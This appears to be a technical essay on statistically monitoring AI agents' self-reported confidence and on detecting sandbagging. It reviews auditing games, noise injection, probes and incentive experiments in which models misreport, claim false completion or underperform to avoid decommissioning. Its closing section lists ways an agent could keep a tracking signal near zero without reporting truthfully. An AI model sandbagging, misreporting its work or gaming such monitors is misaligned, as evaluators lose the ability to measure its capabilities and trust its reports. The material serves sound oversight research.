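The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, as *AMEL* did for its 22 tests. With 200 agents, each test has a false alarm rate of 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm in the whole group is at most 5%. The limit rises from 1.645 standard errors to 3.48, and the 6.18 in the formula becomes 18.7. A 10-point bias then takes 467 reports per agent to detect instead of 155. For an e-process, the equivalent change raises the limit from 20 to 4,000, and detection takes about 2.8 times as long. The number of tests has to include every direction and task type the monitor examines, as well as every agent.

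Retesting flagged agents on new reports takes fewer graded reports than the Bonferroni correction. Suppose the first test uses 214 reports per agent at the 5% level, and each flagged agent then takes a second test with 372 new reports at the 0.5% level. Each test has 90% power against a 10-point bias, so the two together have 81% power. If all 200 agents are honest, about ten reach the second test, and the expected number of false alarms after both tests is 0.05. The total is about 46,500 graded reports, half the 93,400 that the Bonferroni correction needs.

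The second test has to use new data, because the first batch was selected for looking bad. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) shows how much fresh data helps in a related problem, searching a model's mistakes for patterns. In one setting, when the mistakes were shuffled so that no real pattern remained, the search still reported at least one pattern 22.6% of the time. Requiring a pattern to also pass a check on separate data reduced this to 8.4%. With small samples, however, the method rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points.

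### Noise in the outcomes

Grading mistakes raise the number of reports needed even after the monitor corrects for them, because the correction magnifies the remaining noise. With the error rates Datacurve found for SWE-bench Pro and an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, detecting a 10-point bias takes about 296 reports instead of 141.

Without the correction, those error rates create a false bias of 2.9 points, which would give an honest agent a 50% chance of setting off the alarm after about 700 reports, and a higher chance as reports accumulate. A monitor therefore cannot reliably detect a bias smaller than the uncertainty about its grader, however many reports it collects.

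### Getting by with fewer reports

**Pairing.** After an update, the owner can also reduce the number of reports needed by running the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks and comparing their errors task by task. With separate tasks and a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a 10-point change takes about 309 tasks per version. About 120 tasks are enough if both versions run on the same tasks, state the same probabilities and have different outcomes on only a fifth of the tasks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical inputs to look for influences on models' decisions that the models did not mention. With 766 to 2,500 pairs, it detected effects as small as 1.5 to 2.2 points.

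Repeating each task can also help when the agent's results vary from run to run. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

**Grouping by stakes.** Suppose all the inflated reports in the earlier example concern software releases, which make up a tenth of the agent's work. Half of the release reports are then inflated by 50 points, so the bias in that group is 25 points, and 25 release reports are enough to detect it. The agent produces 25 release reports in about 250 tasks, about a tenth of the 2,470 needed to detect the bias in the overall mean. The owner should choose the groups before looking at the errors, because searching many groups for a bias requires the same correction as testing many agents.

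**Scaling by expected variance.** If an agent says 95% and succeeds 90% of the time, a test that accounts for the smaller scatter of its errors needs about 150 reports instead of 618. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) makes the same calculation for automated safety graders. Its two-sided test needs about 185 cases to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in how often a grader changes its verdict. If an agent's tasks are split evenly between stated confidences of 50% and 95%, with a 5-point bias on both, dividing each error by its expected standard deviation reduces the requirement from about 380 reports to 260. Scaling slows detection if the bias affects only the harder tasks.

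### When no alarm sounds

A silent monitor shows that the mean error stayed below the limit. It does not show that the bias is zero. To find out which biases remain plausible, the owner can calculate a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = mean error + 1.645 × *σ* / √*n*

Suppose the mean error after 155 reports is +2 points. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the upper bound is 2 + 6.6 = 8.6 points. The data rule out a bias of 10 points at this confidence level, but not a bias of 5 points. If the mean had been just below the alarm limit of 6.6 points, the monitor would also have raised no alarm, but the bound would have been about 13 points. The owner therefore needs to see the mean and the bound, not just whether there was an alarm. If the 155 reports came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as about 28 independent reports, and the bound for a mean of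 +2 rises to 17.5 points.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call it "fundamentally flawed" to calculate a test's power by treating the observed error as the true bias. A mean exactly at the limit always gives a power of about 50%, so any monitor that raised no alarm would appear to have less than 50% power, whatever its sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest effect that its experiment could detect with 80% power. For 155 reports, that effect is the 10 points in the table.

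For claims that are simply true or false, the bound depends on the number of checks. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran an agent repeatedly on office tasks and counted the runs that damaged data. When a task had no damage in eight runs, the 95% interval for its damage rate still reached 37%. With no damage in 16 runs, it reached 21%. Kaur calculates that if 520 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This bound is informative even though the same 520 prompts have only 23% power to detect a drop in the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

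The simple upper bound is valid only if it is calculated once, at a planned time. An owner who wants a bound after every report can run an e-process against each possible size of bias and keep the sizes not yet ruled out. At 155 reports, this bound would be about 10 points above the mean error, even with a stake chosen for that sample size, compared with 6.6 points for the simple bound.

Any such bound applies to the average over the tasks in the sample. The agent that inflates its release reports by an average of 25 points has an overall bias of only 2.5 points, well within the 8.6-point bound. A sample of 155 tasks would contain only about 15 releases, too few to put a bound within 21 points of their mean error. Kaur adds that failures on test prompts can't be used to bound failures in real use unless the two kinds of prompt are known to be similar. Drawing the sample at random from the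 agent's actual work removes much of that uncertainty, if the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check.

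## Sandbagging: when performance is lowered along with the report

An agent that deliberately does badly on a test can still predict its score correctly, and its signed error is then zero. A tracking signal on self-reports can therefore detect sandbagging only if the agent's reported score differs from its actual score. The table shows the possibilities for an agent that can solve 80% of a problem set.

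| What the agent does | Score it predicts | Score it gets | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its best and predicts accurately | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Lowers its score and its prediction | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lowers only its score | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| Lowers only its prediction | 50% | 80% | −30 points |

If an agent lowers only its score, a monitor would flag it, but wrongly as overconfident. If it lowers only its reported prediction, the result looks the same as honest underconfidence. If it lowers both, collecting more reports will not help, because the missing 30 points do not appear in the errors. The evaluator needs an estimate of the agent's capability that depends on neither its report nor its score.

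Most known cases of sandbagging come from models that researchers instructed or trained to do it, but a few arose without instructions. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, gave math problems to Mistral Large, an older model, after it had read a developer's note that doing too well would prevent its release. It underperformed, even though it had been told to do its best work. But such cases are not easy to find. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, placed 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) in simple tests where misbehaving would let them avoid a threat such as decommissioning. None reliably behaved well just because it suspected a test.

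### Scores below chance

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. One test they use requires the patient to choose an answer to every question. A patient who doesn't know the answers has to guess and will score close to chance, so one who scores far below chance must have recognized the right answers and avoided them.

On a test of 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The chance of guessing 17 or fewer correctly is under 4%, so a score that low rejects guessing at the 5% level.

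The test catches only extreme sandbagging. Suppose a model knows 80 of the 100 answers and guesses the other 20, getting five of them right. To score 17, it would have to give wrong answers to 68 of the 80 questions it knows. The agent that lowers its score from 80% to 50% stays well above chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests. When such a score occurs on a two-option test, it almost certainly reflects deliberate wrong answers.

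Cacioli tried the idea on three small language models. Each model was told to underperform deliberately and answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Random guessing would score about 10%. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, so none was below chance.

The models failed to show the pattern for different reasons. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before to roughly 60% to 90% of the questions. Llama-3-8B followed it, but mainly by favoring certain positions in the list, with E or F making up 58% of its answers. On physics questions where the correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 points.

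Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers. When instructed to choose the option least likely to be correct, they scored below 10% in seven of their eight subject tests, and Qwen scored 2.4% in economics. A general request to underperform apparently did not lead them to identify and avoid the right answer. Llama did not score below chance even with the more specific instruction.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), reordered the options to check whether Llama's choices depended on the options' positions or their content. Llama chose E for 51% of the questions in the original order and 50% in the new one. On a scale where 1 means a model uses all ten positions equally, the instruction to underperform lowered Llama's figure from 0.97 to 0.68. An evaluator can calculate this figure without knowing any correct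 answers.

The evidence for this signal is still limited. Llama kept the same letter on only 37% of individual questions, below the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a fixed preference. Only one model showed the pattern, the false alarm rate is unknown, and the signal may disappear in more capable models.

### The UK auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of detection methods. It describes a blind exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on at least one test and three that were benign, and a blue team of auditors had to find the sandbaggers. The red team could switch the sandbagging off, so it knew how much the sandbagging lowered each model's performance.

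Without permission to train the models, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They had spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and declared one of the sandbaggers the only model fit to deploy.

With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. They identified the sandbagger they had missed before and cleared one benign model, but they lost confidence in their one earlier success and stopped flagging that model.

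Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct classifications on average, and it would give one or none about 19% of the time. Five models are therefore too few to show that the auditors did worse than chance. But the high probabilities they gave to benign models do show how convincing false evidence of sandbagging can be. (The rules required high probabilities to win, which may have led the auditors to exaggerate them.)

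The auditors misread transcripts because harmless quirks looked like deliberate mistakes. One automated analysis flagged a benign model's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half. Prompting was also unreliable, because some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, raised benign models' scores at least as much as sandbaggers' scores. The auditors also suspected one benign model partly because they expected it to be more capable than it was.

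### Training on a correct example

The auditors' most effective method was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. For a given test, they trained the model on a single correct demonstration by a stronger model, then ran the test again. This restored full performance in both sandbaggers, although Taylor and colleagues showed this for one of them only after the game, because the auditors had run out of time.

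The training sometimes raised benign models' scores too. One improved by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, as did a small reference model, which the auditors knew was benign, on a set of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration.

The gain is also a poor measure of how much sandbagging had lowered a model's score. One sandbagger gained 35 points on a test where switching off the sandbagging raised its score by 13. Part of any gain may come from selection, since the auditors trained each model for many rounds and kept the highest-scoring version.

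Each test also needs its own demonstration. The model that sandbagged on only one kind of task barely improved on it after training on other tasks. For open-ended work such as research, a correct demonstration may not exist.

Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging, even where it cannot prove that sandbagging occurred. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its first score was low. They also warn that their test models may have been easier to restore than a model that sandbags without being made to.

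### Noise and internal probes

In 2024, adding random noise to a model's weights looked like a promising way to detect sandbagging. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and random changes to them usually make it worse. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability, so the score rises. Tice and colleagues measured this with an improvement ratio:

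improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. Mistral Large had a ratio of 1.52 after reading a note that a high score would prevent its release, compared with 1.08 when the note warned against a low score. Tice and colleagues concluded that the method gave a reliable signal across different kinds of model.

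The ratio has two weaknesses. It uses the best result from about 100 noise levels in each of five trials, so luck alone can push an honest model's ratio above 1. It also depends heavily on the starting score. No score can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.3 means the model started below 10%. If the agent that scores 50% but is capable of 80% regained its full ability, its ratio would be only 1.6.

After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on the two sandbaggers. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the variation within either group, so the ratio could not reliably identify sandbagging on any one task. They had typically seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only prompted to sandbag.

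The auditors trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish activity when a model is told to be honest from activity when it is told to be dishonest. The probes gave high deception scores across many tests for the sandbagger that the auditors missed in the first phase, but the auditors did not trust this result enough to act on it. They had some reason for doubt, because the probes also responded to harmless habits and scored the other sandbagger no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was not.

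Later work suggests that one general-purpose probe will not be enough. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but they made that choice knowing the answers.

Sandbagging seems especially hard to detect with probes trained on other kinds of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on role-playing examples had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. Restricting the probe to selected features of the model's activity raised the AUROC to 0.662. The experiment covered only one small, older model.

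### Patterns in a sequence of scores

An evaluator without access to a model's weights can still examine the order of its scores, which may reveal sandbagging. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this using a survival bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards without letting its total reward cross a limit.

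Here the agent takes 50 tests of dangerous capability and chooses one of five actions on each. Scores run from 0 for a safe response to 90 for an extremely dangerous one. The most dangerous action averages 78.4 and the safest averages 2.4. The agent's objective favors high scores, but the evaluators shut it down if its running total reaches a threshold. If it stays below the threshold, it can act freely for a set number of further steps.

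When the threshold is lenient, the agent's best strategy is to start with the most dangerous action and then hold back to stay under the limit. It has to hold back sooner when the threshold is strict, and it has more reason to hold back when a longer period of freedom follows.

The statistical test compares this strategy with honest incompetence, which Dyer and colleagues represent as an agent that always takes the safest action:

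likelihood ratio = probability of the scores if incompetent / probability of the scores if sandbagging

A high ratio suggests incompetence, and a low one suggests sandbagging. A score of 90 has a probability of 1% under the safest action and 75% under the most dangerous one, so a single 90 divides the ratio by 75 if a sandbagger would be taking the most dangerous action at that point. Once a sandbagger has switched permanently to the safest action, its scores follow the same distribution as an incompetent agent's and provide no further evidence.

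The test's accuracy therefore depends on how many high scores a sandbagger can get and still survive. With a threshold of 500, it can score 90 five times. In simulations with 10,000 sequences for each hypothesis, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly at this threshold, even when survival brought an enormous number of free steps. With a threshold of 100, the agent can score 90 only once, so it had to hide its ability almost from the start. This made the test almost useless when survival brought just 100 free steps.

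A threshold of 100 would also be unfair to harmless agents in this model. An agent that always took the safest action would average 120 over the 50 tests and, by exact calculation, would reach the threshold about 55% of the time.

The test starts by assuming that the agent is sandbagging, so a 5% significance level means that the test will wrongly clear 5% of sandbaggers. That level doesn't limit the share of incompetent agents that the test fails to clear. The evaluator also has to know what actions the agent can take, what it hopes to gain and how a genuinely incompetent agent would behave.

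Dyer and colleagues suggest hiding from the agent both how strict the threshold is and how much freedom it might have later. They acknowledge that an agent that knew about the test might sandbag differently. All their results come from simulations, and Cacioli describes the approach as empirically untested.

### A tracking signal on predicted and measured scores

A tracking signal could still help to detect sandbagging if it used a different error. The design below is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tested it. For each evaluation, the evaluator predicts the agent's score from other evidence and calculates

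capability error = measured score − predicted score

The measured score takes the place of the agent's report, and the prediction takes the place of the truth. A negative error therefore means the agent showed less ability than predicted. The prediction could come from related tests, earlier versions of the model, or the model's score after training on a correct demonstration.

Predictions can be wrong for ordinary reasons, as when the auditors overestimated a benign model. To allow for this, the evaluator can pair each risky evaluation with a harmless one of similar format and difficulty, and subtract the harmless error from the risky one:

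*d* = capability error on the risky evaluation − capability error on the harmless evaluation

If the agent is simply weaker than expected, both errors are negative and largely cancel. If it is holding back only on the risky tasks, *d* is negative. Over *k* pairs of evaluations, the signal is

signal = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / (*σ*√*k*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *d* for an agent that is doing its best. Suppose each score comes from 100 tasks with a success rate of about 80%, which gives it a standard deviation of 4 points, and predictions have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then *σ* is √(2 × (4² + 5²)), or about 9 points. The table gives an invented example.

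| Subject | Risky tasks, predicted and measured | Harmless tasks, predicted and measured | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 78%, 50% | 80%, 79% | −27 |
| Chemistry | 74%, 55% | 76%, 73% | −16 |
| Cybersecurity | 81%, 70% | 79%, 81% | −13 |

The differences sum to −56, and the signal is −56 / (9 × √3), or about −3.6. If all the errors were independent and normally distributed, an agent doing its best would produce a signal this low less than once in 5,000 times. If the agent had forecast its risky scores as 50%, 55% and 70%, a tracking signal on its own reports would be exactly zero. (Checking it after every new pair would require an e-process or a similar test.)

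Some evidence suggests that comparison with harmless tasks can reveal selective underperformance. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent open-weight models on 150 hazardous and 150 harmless questions in the same three subjects. It used each model's accuracy under ordinary instructions as the predicted accuracy. In one condition, the models were told to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer could help someone cause serious harm. Their accuracy fell by 17 to 36 points more on the hazardous questions than on the harmless ones.

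This shows that the comparison can detect a large effect, but the models were following an explicit instruction. When Qi and colleagues instead told them only that they were being evaluated, six of the seven did relatively worse on the hazardous questions, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. With a *σ* of 9 points, a single pair of evaluations would usually reveal a 30-point gap, but a 3-point gap would take about 56 pairs to detect.

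The most closely matched comparison asks a model the same question in different settings. Haroen and colleagues prompted the model Kimi K2.6 to protect a hidden goal and asked it data-analysis questions, either plainly or with a note presenting them as a test of dangerous capabilities. Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of the plain ones.

Kimi often doubted that the note was genuine. After training on invented documents that made the note credible, it sandbagged on 96% of the questions with the note and still did not sandbag on any without it. The gap between the two settings therefore depends on what the model believes about the test. A small gap may mean only that the model doesn't expect a high score to have consequences.

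The proposed signal works only if the agent does its best on the harmless tasks and the predictions come from evidence that sandbagging has not distorted. If earlier versions of the model were also sandbagging, their low scores would lower the prediction and the shortfall would disappear. The prediction errors also have to be independent. If the evaluator overestimates hazardous knowledge in every subject for the same reason, the errors will add up just as they would if the agent were sandbagging.

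A model can also score low on risky tasks for innocent reasons. It may refuse to answer, or its developer may have removed hazardous material from its training data. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives two more reasons, infrastructure failures and the cost of drawing out a model's best performance, and notes that developers can train models in ways that raise benchmark scores without making the models more useful. If a developer has raised scores this way only on the harmless tests, the risky scores will look low by comparison. The evaluator should count refusals separately, rerun tests that failed for technical reasons and choose harmless tests that are no more familiar to the model than the risky ones.

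The comparison would miss an agent that underperforms equally on risky and harmless tasks, because *d* would be close to zero. One of the sandbaggers in the auditing game underperformed on a wide range of ordinary tests. A second series of capability errors, without the subtraction, could reveal such a broad shortfall, but an overestimate of the agent's general ability would look the same. Training the agent on a correct demonstration would then be a useful check. Such training restored this sandbagger's performance across the tests, although a benign model might also improve.

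## Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm means an agent's mean signed error has probably moved away from zero, or away from its usual level. A faulty grader, harder tasks, an ambiguous question, honest overconfidence and self-serving misreporting can all set off the same alarm. It makes sense to check them in that order, because the first checks take the least work and a problem with the grader or the tasks can look like a problem with the agent.

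### Grading, tasks and wording

Suppose an agent is usually about 10 points overconfident, and an alarm goes off when its mean error reaches +20. The agent states an 80% chance of success on average, and 60% of its recent tasks passed the tests. The owner had just switched to new tests, so people regrade a random sample by hand. They find that the new tests pass 90% of correct work and 5% of failed work. By the grader correction given earlier, the true success rate is

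(0.60 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.65

and the error is about +15, not +20.

The other five points may come from the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent has always been 22 points overconfident on hard tasks and 5 points overconfident on easy ones, and the share of hard tasks has risen from 30% to 60%. The expected mean error used to be

0.3 × 22 + 0.7 × 5 = 10.1

and is now

0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 5 = 15.2

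That accounts for the rest of the alarm. The agent is still overconfident, but no more than before. If the error had grown within both groups, the owner could next check whether a new model version was the cause by running the old version on the same tasks.

The agent may also be answering a different question from the one the owner had in mind. The sharp rise in false completion reports described earlier came after Wang and colleagues both removed a tool and reassigned the remaining step. In a follow-up with eight models, they made the two changes separately, and each raised the rate of false completion reports. A model may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do, while the user takes it to mean that the problem is solved. The owner can test this by asking separately whether the problem is solved and whether the agent has anything left to do. An agent that has handed a task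 over should answer no to both questions.

Repeating the original question doesn't help find the cause. When models had wrongly reported completion, Wang and colleagues asked them again, and all 820 replies repeated the error. A consistent wrong answer fits a misunderstanding as well as it fits a false claim.

### Telling a constant shift from a growing one

If the grader, tasks and wording all check out, the next step is to see how the error varies with the stated value. Economists do this with a regression that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969. For an agent's stated probabilities, it is

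outcome = *a* + *b* × stated probability + noise

A calibrated agent has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Rearranging the formula gives

expected signed error = −*a* + (1 − *b*) × stated probability

The error is the same at every stated value if *b* is 1, and rises with the stated value if *b* is below 1. The table shows two invented agents that state 50%, 70% and 90% equally often.

| Stated probability | First agent's success rate | Error | Second agent's success rate | Error |
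|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | +20 | 40% | +10 |
| 70% | 50% | +20 | 50% | +20 |
| 90% | 70% | +20 | 60% | +30 |
| Regression | *a* = −0.20, *b* = 1 | | *a* = 0.15, *b* = 0.5 | |

Both agents have a mean error of +20 points, but they need different corrections. The owner can subtract 20 points from any figure the first agent states. For the second agent, the owner can halve the stated figure and add 15 points, so a stated 95% becomes 62.5%.

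The slope can also be greater than 1, which is how the hard-easy effect appears in this regression. A line through the two LifeEval averages quoted earlier has a slope of about 1.8.

Estimating a slope takes more data than estimating a mean. About 39 tasks are enough to detect the 20-point mean error with 80% power, but distinguishing the second agent's slope from 1 takes about 230. The regression also needs variation in the stated values, so it reveals little about an agent that states nearly the same confidence every time.

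### When a biased forecast is rational

A regression can describe a bias but can't show whether it is a mistake. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examines the argument that biased forecasts can be the best choice for a forecaster who loses more from errors in one direction than in the other. For example, if empty shelves cost a shop more than surplus stock does, it should forecast sales on the high side.

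The size of the bias follows from the costs. Suppose the loss is the squared error, multiplied by one cost for over-reporting and another for under-reporting. If the true chance of success is *p* and the agent states *r*, the expected loss is

cost of over-reporting × (1 − *p*) × *r*² + cost of under-reporting × *p* × (1 − *r*)²

and it is lowest when

stated odds = true odds × (cost of under-reporting / cost of over-reporting)

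If under-reporting costs one and a half times as much, an agent with a true chance of 60% should state about 69%.

Elliott and colleagues tested this idea on forecasts of US output growth by 108 professional forecasters, 90 of whom predicted too little growth on average. A Mincer-Zarnowitz test at the 5% level found bias in 29 forecasters, when chance alone would produce about five. That test assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad. Once the researchers allowed one direction to be worse than the other, the share of forecasters who failed the test fell to about 5%. For most forecasters, predicting too much growth only had to be between 1 and 2.3 times as bad as predicting too little.

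An AI agent may have no money at stake, but training could have a similar effect if it penalized expressions of doubt more than unfounded confidence. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex gave itself an average 73% chance of success but succeeded 35% of the time. Those averages would fit a forecaster penalized five times as heavily for under-reporting as for over-reporting.

A single average can't test this explanation, because some ratio of penalties for under-reporting and over-reporting always fits it. Elliott and colleagues therefore require one ratio to fit all of a forecaster's errors, including those that follow unusually high forecasts or large past mistakes. The LifeEval averages fail this kind of test. The stated odds were about 4.9 times the true odds on the hardest questions and about 0.4 times on the easiest. Under-reporting would have to be penalized much more than over-reporting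 on hard questions and much less on easy ones, so ordinary miscalibration is a simpler explanation.

Passing the test is only weak evidence of rationality. Elliott and colleagues warn that the test probably has little power for individual forecasters, some of whom had made only about 20 forecasts. They also show that poor use of information and unequal losses from over- and underprediction can offset each other, so that a standard test detects neither.

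### Experiments that separate the causes

Economists usually have to infer a forecaster's incentives, but the owner of an agent can change them. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends keeping the tasks the same and varying only the wording about incentives. The table lists four experiments of this kind.

| What the owner varies | If the reports change | If they don't change |
|---|---|---|
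| What the agent gains from a high report | The reports respond to incentives | Miscalibration is more likely, but a habit from training remains possible |
| Who will read the report | The reports depend on the audience | The bias is the same for every reader, which does not make it honest |
| Whether the question is about the agent or a generic one | The agent describes itself differently from other AI systems | The bias probably concerns the task or AI systems in general |
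| Whether the same task has high or low stakes | The bias depends on the consequences | One correction may work at both levels |

Hasani Balyani (2026), in *Read, Then Shade?*, had small models that accept images report the position of a red circle on a numbered line to a client, who would move to whatever number they gave. The prompt offered a simulated payment for either the true number or a number three units to one side. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the correct number for all 120 images, both in a neutral test and when the payment rewarded accuracy. When the payment favored the false number, it gave that number for 87 of the images. It did so for all 120 scenes when the prompt also stated the true position in words, so misreading can't explain those errors. Gemma 3 4B read only 75 of the images correctly, so misreading and the payment are both possible causes of its errors.

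Qwen may have treated the offer as a hint about what to write, so this result doesn't show that the model was seeking the payment. The prompt said that the payments were simulated, and under one of five wordings of the offer Qwen almost never gave the false number.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) ruled out miscalibration by telling a model its true chance of success on each task. The model earned a fee whenever the user gave it the task, whether or not it succeeded. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real tasks, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentive increased miscalibration and made the reports less informative.

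Their model also gives an agent a reason to under-report its confidence. The user sees a result only after delegating the task, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by stating low confidence and not being given the task. The monitor then never records a failure. Delegating a random sample of low-confidence tasks would provide some of the missing results.

There is less evidence on changing the reader. When Hasani Balyani told four models that the client wanted the true number, three still misreported it in every text case. Blandfort and Pawar found that framing a question as anonymous did not stop models from denying bad behavior, and that more explicit questions could strengthen the denials. Gemini's average predicted rate of reward hacking (scoring points without doing what the task intended) fell from 0.75 to 0 when the question described the behavior as picking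 the wrong answer for points.

The generic-agent comparison, which revealed the flattering shift described earlier, is limited because models may interpret its two questions differently. A model asked "Would you do this?" may state a policy, such as "I would not", while a model asked about AI agents in general may estimate a frequency. In 27% of paired answers, models gave exactly zero for themselves and a higher figure for a generic agent, and the reverse happened in 3%. The difference is evidence of a favorable bias, but not of an intention to mislead. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their incentive experiments could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

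To test the effect of stakes, the owner could give the agent the same task once as practice and once as a live release. Elliott and colleagues made a rougher comparison, between forecasters in different jobs. Their test of rationality treated overprediction and underprediction as equally bad. At the 10% level, it rejected rationality for none of six academics, one of 12 industry forecasters and six of 15 in banking. This fits the idea that academics have less reason to lean one way, but the groups are small and may differ in other respects. Giving one agent identical tasks removes those other differences.

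### Opposite biases that cancel

Suppose an agent overstates its chances by 30 points on the fifth of its tasks with the highest stakes, and understates them by 7.5 points on the rest. Its mean error is

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−7.5) = 0

Over 200 tasks, the important ones add 12 to the running sum and the others subtract 12. More data will not help, because the true mean of the combined series is zero. Errors would also have canceled in Hasani Balyani's experiment if the analysis had ignored which side the payment favored. Half of the payments favored a number to the left and half favored one to the right, so the signed errors of Qwen's 120 text reports sum to zero even though every report was wrong by three units.

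The remedy is to keep a separate chart for each level of stakes. A one-time test would need about 18 high-stakes reports to detect the 30-point bias, and the agent would produce that many in about 90 tasks. Detecting the smaller bias in the other reports would take about 275.

Each stage of the work should also have its own chart, because errors differ from one stage to the next. Two levels of stakes, three stages and two directions make 12 tests. Dividing a 5% false alarm rate among them raises the number of reports needed to detect the 30-point bias from 18 to 34 in the affected group. This modest increase is worthwhile because the combined chart could never detect the bias.

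### Choosing a response

**Recalibration** works well when an agent reports honestly but with a stable bias. It takes little effort, and Platt scaling removed nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's average error on the tasks used to fit it. It works less well when incentives distort the reports. If an agent states high confidence on both good and bad prospects, no formula can separate them afterwards. Arghal and colleagues calculated that their model's reports destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating, and that 71% of this loss came from information missing from the reports. Even a user who understood exactly how the agent exaggerated could recover only the other 29% of the loss.

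**Requiring evidence** works for claims that a record can settle, such as which files the agent opened or whether a customer's phone works. It does little for stated probabilities. It can also do harm if the software enforces it too strictly. Wang and colleagues compared a setup that ended a session when a progress tag was missing with one that ended it when the agent replied without calling a tool. The first setup's task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower, although the two setups also had different instructions. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the first setup's sessions, while false claims of completion ended 1.6%. A missing report should therefore lead to a check rather than end the session.

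**Restricting the agent** limits the damage even when the cause is unknown. In 13 of the 17 agent frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed, a signal generated by the model normally decides when the work is finished. Where software can read the true state directly, it can make that decision instead. The owner can also stop delegating some tasks. In Arghal and colleagues' model, where the user can always do the job successfully, delegation pays only if

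chance of success > 1 − (cost of doing it oneself − agent's fee) / value of the job

If a job is worth $100 and costs $40 to do yourself or $10 to delegate, delegating is better only if the agent's success rate is above 70%. An agent that reports an 80% success rate but succeeds 60% of the time should not get the job.

**Retraining** is the only one of the four that aims to change the agent's reporting. It is also the hardest to reverse, and it makes every existing baseline outdated.

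### Training on the signal

An agent trained to keep a tracking signal near zero may learn to do that without reporting truthfully. Suppose the training penalty is the square of the running sum of errors, *S*. If the next task has a true chance of success *p* and the agent states *r*, the expected penalty is

(*S* + *r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *r* = *p* − *S*. After overstating its chances by a total of 0.3, an agent with a 70% chance of success would do best to state 40%. The penalty rewards it for offsetting one false report with another.

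An agent could also keep the statistic within its limits in other ways. If it succeeds on 35% of its tasks, it could state a 35% chance of success every time, which gives a mean error of zero but doesn't help anyone choose between tasks. It could exaggerate on important tasks and be modest on trivial ones, as in the example above. If the monitor scores only explicit claims, the agent could avoid mentioning what it left out.

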